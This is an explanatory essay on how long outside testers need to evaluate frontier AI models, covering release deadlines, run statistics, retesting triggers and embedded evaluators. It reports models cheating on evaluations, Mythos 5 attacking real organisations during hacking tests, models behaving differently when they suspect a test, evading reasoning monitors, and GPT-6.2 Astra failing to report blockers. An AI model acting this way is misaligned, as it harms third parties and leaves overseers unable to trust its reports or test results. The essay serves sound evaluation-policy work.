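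Better evidence against it comes from deadlines unrelated to how long a review has taken. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved far more drugs in December than in any other month. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. Nobody had told these regulators to finish by then, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that they were trying to complete pending work before the holiday or the end of the year.

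Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs. They were no more novel, and companies did not seem to have timed their riskier applications for December approval. The increase was also larger in years when more of the approvals fell in December. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure because people don't report every problem, and drugs that more people take get more reports. But the result held in the United States after the researchers adjusted for how widely each drug was used.

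Together, these studies make it likely that approvals rushed to meet a date are somewhat less safe. The size of the effect is unclear, and the highest odds ratios are probably too high.

The FDA's deadline is counted from the day a company submits its application, so if a drug company finishes its trials three months late, the deadline moves back three months and the reviewers lose no time. An AI company's launch date doesn't move automatically, so when training finishes late, the testers have less time. The drug studies are therefore evidence only about the pressure to approve as a deadline approaches, not about the effects of starting testing late.

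FDA reviewers also have much more evidence than AI testers do, because human trials of a drug typically last five to ten years. An FDA deadline shortens only the review of the finished results, while a fixed release date for an AI model can shorten the tests themselves. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours of discovering a problem, much faster than a drug recall. It can't restrict copies that people have downloaded.

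The pressure to approve may be stronger in an AI company than at the FDA. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and that the punishment is quick and certain. The FDA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. But a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. An AI company is in the same position, but it also earns the money from the launch.

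### What deadlines are good for

The FDA's deadlines were meant to get drugs to patients sooner. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that patients went without drugs because the agency took too long to approve them, even when it would eventually do so anyway. KFF Health News reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. This was partly because the new fees paid for more reviewers, whereas AI testers seldom get extra staff when a company sets a launch date.

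Approving drugs earlier can save lives even if it causes some harm. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and they acknowledged that if regulators are generally too cautious, faster reviews might do more good than harm. Even then, relaxing the standard only in December would make little sense.

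A similar argument supports releasing AI models quickly. Kahn quotes Pachocki as writing that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". A model that finds software flaws helps the people who have to fix them, and each week of delay leaves those flaws open longer. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a weaker reason to keep a fixed release date for everyone else, since attackers can use the same abilities.

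Deadlines can also make testers work better. There is always another test to run, and without a date a cautious team might never finish. The GPT-4o team held its dry runs and booked its evaluators early because it knew time would be short. But the FDA's deadlines were a remedy for reviews that took years. Outside testers of AI models have usually had between a few days and four weeks, so there is little delay to remove.

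The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called schedules "essential tools" and recommended that NASA set a flight schedule that matched its available resources. It also recommended regular reviews of each deadline to make sure that NASA understood and accepted any extra risk involved in meeting it.

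## What testing time is spent on

A realistic schedule starts with an estimate of how long testing takes. The best public record for a frontier model is METR's account of its two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gives the dates, the number of runs, and how METR used them.

### Getting started

Testers first need a working connection to the model. A day after METR received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it got a second connection that also showed the model's written reasoning. The same day, it sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide what it was thinking. The most important answers took five days to arrive. METR could run tests in the meantime, but it relied on the answers to interpret the results. It did not verify the answers independently.

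Testers then adapt their software. The connection METR used could not request several answers at once, so each step used more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. METR therefore raised its limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever allowed.

Tasks also go out of date as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it had to build longer ones. This is slow because METR mostly measures a task's length by having people do it, and a 20-hour task can take a contractor 20 hours before any model tries it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a newer test, MirrorCode, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.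 Testers could not design and calibrate tasks that long in a two-week window, so they need to have them ready before the model arrives.

Dangerous tests also need a secure environment. When UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, it gave the model internet access, as a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI reported the incident on 4 August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs such tests. Most evaluation work resumed in the week of 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This was about eight weeks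 after UK AISI reported the incident, twice the longest published testing window.

### Running the tests

Elicitation can change a test result more than moving from one model to the next. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its coding agent, and got a preliminary time horizon of less than an hour. With METR's own scaffold, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR used slightly different tasks for the two, so the comparison is rough, but a tester who had tried only Codex would probably have badly underestimated the model. METR saw only modest gains from raising the token budget beyond 5 million tokens per attempt.

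METR ran out of time with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 before it had finished this work. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not say with confidence what the models were unable to do.

Long tasks are the hardest to repeat. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that, by METR's estimate, would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each, including three by an early checkpoint. People had to score the results by hand.

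### Reading the transcripts

Testers read transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during a run, to find out whether a failure came from the model or from a broken task, and whether the model succeeded without cheating. METR had an AI monitor screen 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to almost 3 hours 30 minutes.

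*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model UK AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Testers can't rely on asking the model afterwards, because models said their cheating was wrong less than half the time. On one task, which UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own systems, but the score alone would have shown only that it failed the task.

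UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It acknowledges that this delays results, and warns that faster releases may leave testers too little time for it. Unchecked scores may mean very little. METR could not get a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even by excluding the runs with cheating, because that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining runs gave a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

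Reviewing test transcripts quickly can also mean missing incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

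### Human trials, reports and repairs

Trials with people, such as Anthropic's three-day virus trial with Opus 4.6, take longer than the days participants spend on them, because organisers have to recruit suitable experts beforehand and score their plans afterwards.

Reporting takes longer when testers have to combine several kinds of evidence. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on test scores, reasoning transcripts and OpenAI's answers, and then needed OpenAI's approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a broader study of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which METR set a four-week assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March.

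Explaining a bad result can take far longer than finding it. UK AISI and Anthropic published their detailed investigations of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, more than 11 weeks after the first report. A developer doesn't always need a full explanation before repairing the model, but a repair based on a guess may stop the behaviour only in the situation that testers tried. Testers therefore have to vary the original test as well as repeat it.

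### What short and long windows allow

Outside testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can use public benchmarks, known attacks and standard prompts, which give a rough idea of what a model can do. They seldom have time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. With 20 business days or more, they can do all three and collect enough runs for sound statistics. This assumes the number of testers stays the same.

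METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went somewhat better than this account would suggest, but METR already had a large set of tasks and had evaluated GPT-5 a few months earlier. A new testing team, or an experienced one testing a very different model, would be closer to the situation Charnock and colleagues describe.

A developer that can't give testers more time can partly compensate by giving them deeper access to the model. For example, it might show them the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. A tester measuring how often the model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question may then need only one run, instead of asking the question many times and counting the answers. But testers also need time to use what they receive, and a team with three days can do little with extensive details about training. For the deepest access, which includes the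 model's internal workings, Charnock and colleagues propose more than 20 business days.

Long testing windows burden the developer, whose staff must support the testers and who may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the early results no longer apply to the released version.

### Work that more computers can shorten

Test runs can take place side by side. Other work has to happen in order, since testers can't interpret results they don't have or retest a repair that nobody has made. Let S be the days of work that must happen in sequence, P the days that the divisible work would take with one unit of capacity, and k the number of units available. The total time T is

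T = S + P/k

Suppose set-up, checking and writing take 10 days in sequence, and the test runs would take 100 days on one group of computers. The whole evaluation takes 30 days with 5 groups, 20 days with 10, and 12 days with 50. Adding more computers cannot bring it below 10 days. This relationship is known as Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra processors can speed up a program.

A serious finding lengthens the sequential part. Suppose the repair takes 3 days, and the second round of testing requires 5 days of sequential work plus all the runs again. With 50 groups of computers, the total rises from 12 days to 22. Even with unlimited computing it would be 18 days, so a 12-day schedule is long enough only if testing finds no serious problems.

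The capacity k also includes people. Ten trained people can read a set of transcripts about ten times as fast as one, but a testing organisation can't hire and train nine more in the week before a launch. AI monitors can do some of the reading, although people still have to check what they flag. Developers may also limit how many requests outside testers can send, in which case more computers won't help the testers.

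### How many clean runs are enough

The number of runs matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its runs and each run is independent. The chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can set that chance to 0.05 and solve for p to get the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a hundred clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

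METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 10 times in each of three scenarios that gave it an opportunity to do something harmful, such as blackmail, and it never did. At 95% confidence, 30 runs without a failure put the average failure rate across these scenarios below about 10%, but 10 runs put the rate for any one scenario only below about 26%. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample.

The table shows how the work grows if each run lasts eight hours and the computers never stop.

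| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time with 100 runs at once | Time with 1,000 runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 days | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 days | 100 days |

A model that fails at 1 in 10,000 tasks and carries out a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, which could range from a badly named file to an attack on someone's computer.

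These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, so 30,000 near-copies of one situation give little evidence about any other. The model must also stay the same throughout. If testers find a failure and the developer repairs it, the earlier clean runs came from a different version, and strictly speaking the count starts again. Even if nobody changes the model, a single failure among n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need 47,000 runs to support the same claim as 30,000 clean ones.

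If testers catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn). In METR's tests, its monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of deliberate underperformance. At that rate, ruling out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 38,000 runs. Human readers might catch more, but one person reading 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would need 125 working weeks.

Targeted tests are better than ordinary runs for finding faults, because red-teamers look for the situations in which a model is most likely to fail. They may find in an afternoon what 30,000 ordinary runs would miss. But when they find nothing, they can't calculate a failure rate for normal use, because nobody knows how much more likely the model was to fail in the situations they chose.

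### Whether discoveries tail off

Each extra week of testing is worth less if testers have already found most of the faults. In 1979, the engineers Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published a simple model of this pattern in ordinary software. The expected number of faults found by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the number that testing would eventually find and b is the rate at which testers find each one that remains. If half of the findable faults surface in the first week, half of the rest surface in the second, and so on. Testers have then found 75% after two weeks, 88% after three and 94% after four. On the same curve, three working days would find about 34%.

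The result depends heavily on the starting rate. If testers find only a quarter of the faults in the first week, they will have found 68% by week four and still have good reason to continue. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that repairs create no new ones. Neither assumption suits AI models well. An obvious jailbreak may appear within minutes, while a failure that needs an unusual chain of events may not appear for months.

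Nobody has established a curve of results against testing effort for frontier models, and recent data cover only parts of the problem. METR found diminishing returns from larger token budgets within single attempts at a task, and Anthropic's final search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first without finding another serious incident. Safeguard testing shows the opposite pattern. The time UK AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but every system they tested was still vulnerable in some way. An hour of testing that would have broken the older safeguards might therefore find nothing in the newer ones, and a company that keeps the same testing time while its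 safeguards improve may conclude that they are secure when their vulnerabilities just take longer to find.

### Models that suspect a test

More runs help only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, UK AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that considers this may not act on it, and other tests might give a different figure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

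The effect on behaviour is harder to measure. The best direct comparison comes from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a task that tempted the model to cheat, it took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

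If they did hold, they would show why the 3/n rule can mislead. A tester whose prompts revealed to the model that it was being tested would measure a cheating rate of about 7%. Running 30,000 more tests would make that estimate very precise, but the model would still cheat almost five times as often when the prompts didn't mention a benchmark.

Anthropic's reviewers found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. This matters because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might take a risk because it thinks nothing is real.

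Mythos 5 seems to have done the latter in UK AISI's hacking test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated.

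When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is harder to interpret. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, compare the model's behaviour with and without hints of a test, or examine its internal workings if the developer allows it. Each of these methods needs preparation, not just a longer run of the same test, and Apollo Research had too little time to prepare with Opus 4.6.

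## When a new version needs new testing

If every update needed full testing, one team could not keep up with frequent releases. A company that ships a new version every two weeks ships 26 a year. If each full evaluation takes a team 20 business days, testing all 26 would take 520, and a team has only about 250 in a year.

If each update inherits the results of the version before it, a dangerous change can reach the public untested. UK AISI found a possible case within a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. With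 so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but UK AISI concluded that ability can jump notably without a new release.

Companies and lawmakers therefore use triggers, which are conditions that call for new tests when a model meets them.

### Elapsed time and computing power

In 2024, Anthropic changed when its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, called for a new comprehensive assessment. It would carry one out after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of post-training improvements, up from three. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more hardware, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the training method makes a fourfold increase. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritise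 frequent tests over thorough ones.

The post's author accepted six months for the time being, but wanted Anthropic to test the final version before each deployment once models came closer to being dangerous. The author acknowledged that this would delay releases and give companies a reason to rush the tests.

Few companies state a testing interval. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies for the research organisation SaferAI. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they commit to testing. Anthropic, the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of compute, scored 100%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least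 every six months. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a low score may still test often, but outsiders can't tell when its tests are overdue.

Anthropic has since changed its approach. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any it has analysed before. This rule gives no compute figure, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, which is the main danger in judging one model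 by another's results.

A fixed interval between tests also gives less protection as progress speeds up. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. In six months, the task length would grow about 1.7-fold at the slower rate and 2.4-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

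### Screening tests

A company can instead run a few quick tests on every version and begin a full evaluation only if the scores jump. If screening takes two days per version and six of the year's 26 versions go on to a full evaluation, the total testing time falls from 520 days to 172, which one team can manage.

However, a screen misses some dangerous changes. If it catches 80% of dangerous changes and three occur in a year, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

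The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows lighter treatment of a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which has usually been through the full risk assessment itself. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. The developer can then do without independent outside evaluators for that risk. Each risk is compared separately, so a developer could rely on the earlier model's results for biological weapons and still have to test the new model fully for hacking.

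The choice of reference model matters because small improvements add up. Suppose a company compares each version only with the one before it and ignores improvements of up to 5%. Ten consecutive versions that each improve by 5% would not trigger new testing, although the tenth would be 63% above the version before the first. Comparing every version with the last one that had a full evaluation would detect the cumulative increase.

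Screening tests also can't measure further improvement once models reach the top score. UK AISI's standard set of hacking tasks includes six that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though UK AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

### Changes outside the model

A model can become more capable without further training. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more than doubled with a different scaffold. UK AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks and expects they would do even better with more. A developer that gives customers a larger token budget, or connects the model to new tools, may therefore need to repeat its tests. The EU code suggests basing triggers for lighter evaluations on user access, computing power during use and a model's "affordances", such as its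 tools and permissions.

Company policies barely cover such changes. Seven of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues studied scored 10% or less for describing how improvements after training affect a model's abilities. The problem would remain even if companies stopped releasing new models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026. Anthropic can still change the tools and limits of the models people already use.

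Repairing a model's safeguards is also an update that can call for new testing. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards to fix a weakness before launch, and its own outside red-teaming found that the final version blocked all the verified jailbreaks for serious hacking. UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Its earlier results applied to a version of the safeguards OpenAI no longer used.

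California's SB 53, a law on the transparency of frontier AI, largely lets developers decide which updates require a new report. A company must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A company can therefore set a threshold that suits its models, but it can also set one that its updates rarely meet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California could implement the law, identifies how detailed these frameworks should be as an open question.

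### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the clearest differences between them was on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Sol never solved it, while Astra solved it in every completed run, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 11 completed runs, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem.

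UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access, so the result doesn't show what Astra could do to a defended company or what an ordinary customer could make it do. But other tests also found a large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard tasks in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

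A rule based only on elapsed time would not have required new tests, whether the interval was three months or six. Outsiders can't apply a rule based on training compute without OpenAI's figures. A screening test would have prompted new testing, because according to OpenAI, scores rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym.

OpenAI used early results in much this way before it released Astra. The model did well enough in preliminary evaluations that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI then expanded its testing of Astra's safeguards and later concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

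Screening for conduct would have been less reliable. Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's trap test, so the result would have given no reason for further tests. However, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new version scored about the same as its predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This looks like the kind of update that could rely on its predecessor's test results.

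In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Someone who doesn't know that a file was missing may rely on work that the model never finished. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions, but customers who use the model through other software may not benefit from those instructions.

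According to the system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Transformer reported that Apollo Research had already found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Both changes make the unchanged scores of GPT-6.2 Astra even weaker evidence.

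Zero Energy can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed. ExploitBench has the same problem, because GPT-6 Astra already scored 100%.

The table shows what each trigger would have indicated under a policy of testing when triggered. OpenAI in fact tested both new models and published a system card for each.

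| Trigger | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three or six months since the last version | No new tests (69 days) | No new tests (75 days) |
| Fourfold effective compute | Depends on OpenAI's training figures | Depends on OpenAI's training figures |
| Jump on ExploitBench | New tests | No jump possible |
| Worse result on OpenAI's conduct tests | Not on the trap test | New tests, because of the unreported obstacles |
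| "Substantially modified" | Not needed, if OpenAI treats it as a new model | Depends on OpenAI's definition, unless it counts as a new model |

Even the version number is a poor guide to whether a model needs new testing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day but rated only Astra as High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

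A sensible rule would have testers run a broad set of quick tests on every version, with tasks hard enough that the current model still fails some of them. If scores jumped in one area, testers would have to do a full evaluation of that area. If the model showed more signs of recognizing tests, they would have to do new work on all the conduct tests, since that awareness affects how they should interpret every one. A time limit would still help catch gradual change, but it shouldn't be the only trigger for new testing.

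### Approving changes in advance

The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Makers want to retrain their software as they collect more data, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

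In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks the maker to describe each planned change, set out a protocol for making it, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. The protocol includes the data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what results the new version must achieve. The FDA recommends planning only a small number of changes, each specific enough to verify.

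Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when an adult patient is about to deteriorate. Its plan for updates allows retraining on new hospital records to reduce false alarms. The company can release an update under the plan only if the software still catches at least 95% of real emergencies in a set of patient records kept out of training. If the company wants to use the software for children, it needs a new authorisation because the plan covers only adults.

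The main attraction of a change control plan for AI models is that every change needs a full evaluation unless the developer shows that it is one of those already approved. Under wording such as "substantially modified", by contrast, only changes that someone judges large enough get scrutiny.

Some updates to general-purpose models would fit this arrangement well. A developer could specify in advance how it will retrain a classifier that blocks questions about weapons, make a model cheaper to run, or add a tool from an agreed list, and commit to the tests that the result must pass. A new round of training meant to make the model more capable fits much less well. The medical software has one use, and its maker can check its warnings against what happened to the patients. A general-purpose model has many uses, and training that improves its programming may also make it better at breaking into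 networks. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold or what protections it will then need. A general-purpose model may also recognize that it is being tested, a problem that the maker of medical software doesn't have.

The plan would also need pass marks, and these are hard to set. Suppose no result were allowed to get worse, and a developer ran 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a decline when nothing had changed. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so almost every update would need a full evaluation. The developer and whoever approves the plan would have to agree beforehand how much each result may decline. None of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues examined set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse,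 such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

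## Ways to fit testing into a release schedule

Triggers reduce the number of full evaluations, but the remaining ones must still fit between the end of training and the release. Companies can do some of the work earlier or faster, or they can delay the release.

### Testing checkpoints during training

Testers who start on a checkpoint can connect their software, find faulty tasks and get first results while training continues. When the final version arrives, they rerun some of the tests to see whether the earlier results still hold. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 this way.

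Starting tests early can also catch problems that a final test would find too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Testing final checkpoints could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

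The method's weakness is that the model keeps changing. Testers can compare capabilities by running the same tasks on both versions, but conduct is harder to compare. Late in development, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they are rewarded for successful results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI showing that, as this training proceeds, models can increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what the user asked. They may also become more alert to tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives rates of test awareness of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Those are different models, so the figures don't measure how much one model changes during training, but they are still a good reason to treat a checkpoint's good conduct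 as provisional.

### Tiered testing

Tiered testing extends screening by adding more than one level of deeper tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a pilot with three tiers. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The second adds manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and takes one to two weeks. The third can include full red-teaming and trials that compare people working with and without the model, and takes several weeks.

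Most of the first tier's one to two weeks may therefore go to checking and reporting, which faster computers would shorten only slightly. Tiers save time only when testing stops early. If "several weeks" means four, a model that goes through all three tiers in sequence could need eight weeks. That model is also the most likely to be dangerous, so a company that schedules two weeks because most versions need no more will run short of time when the tests matter most. Screening a checkpoint partly solves this problem because the deeper tests can then begin before training ends.

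UK AISI called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards. It did not know how reliably results from a lower tier predict results from a higher one.

Testers' access to a model can also be tiered. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers may only need to send prompts and read answers for a minor update, but should get limited access to the model's internal workings when its abilities jump significantly. They reserve the deepest access for step changes and for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the tests.

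### Preparing before the model exists

Much of the set-up doesn't require a model. Testers can build tasks, recruit experts and secure their computers before they receive one, and lawyers can agree on confidentiality and publication once instead of before every release. Charnock and colleagues recommend using standard terms to reduce negotiation and having a member of the developer's staff coordinate the evaluation. A coordinator with answers ready could have spared METR much of its five-day wait over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

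CAISI's standing agreements with developers already settle some of this in advance, and OpenAI's GPT-4o team held dry runs and booked evaluators before its tests began. But tests prepared early can be too easy by the time the model arrives, and the longer a test exists, the more likely it is to end up in training data. New abilities can also make old security arrangements inadequate, as UK AISI discovered when Mythos 5 attacked real systems.

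### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the AI company, with standing access to its models, documents and staff. This saves set-up time for each model and lets the evaluator follow training as it happens. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first of three steps that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that autumn for building AI more carefully. He committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals.

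By mid-October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to redact information in predefined sensitive categories. Anthropic also decides what falls within those categories.

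METR published its first results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised METR. If the faster pace continues, a checkpoint result will go out of date sooner.

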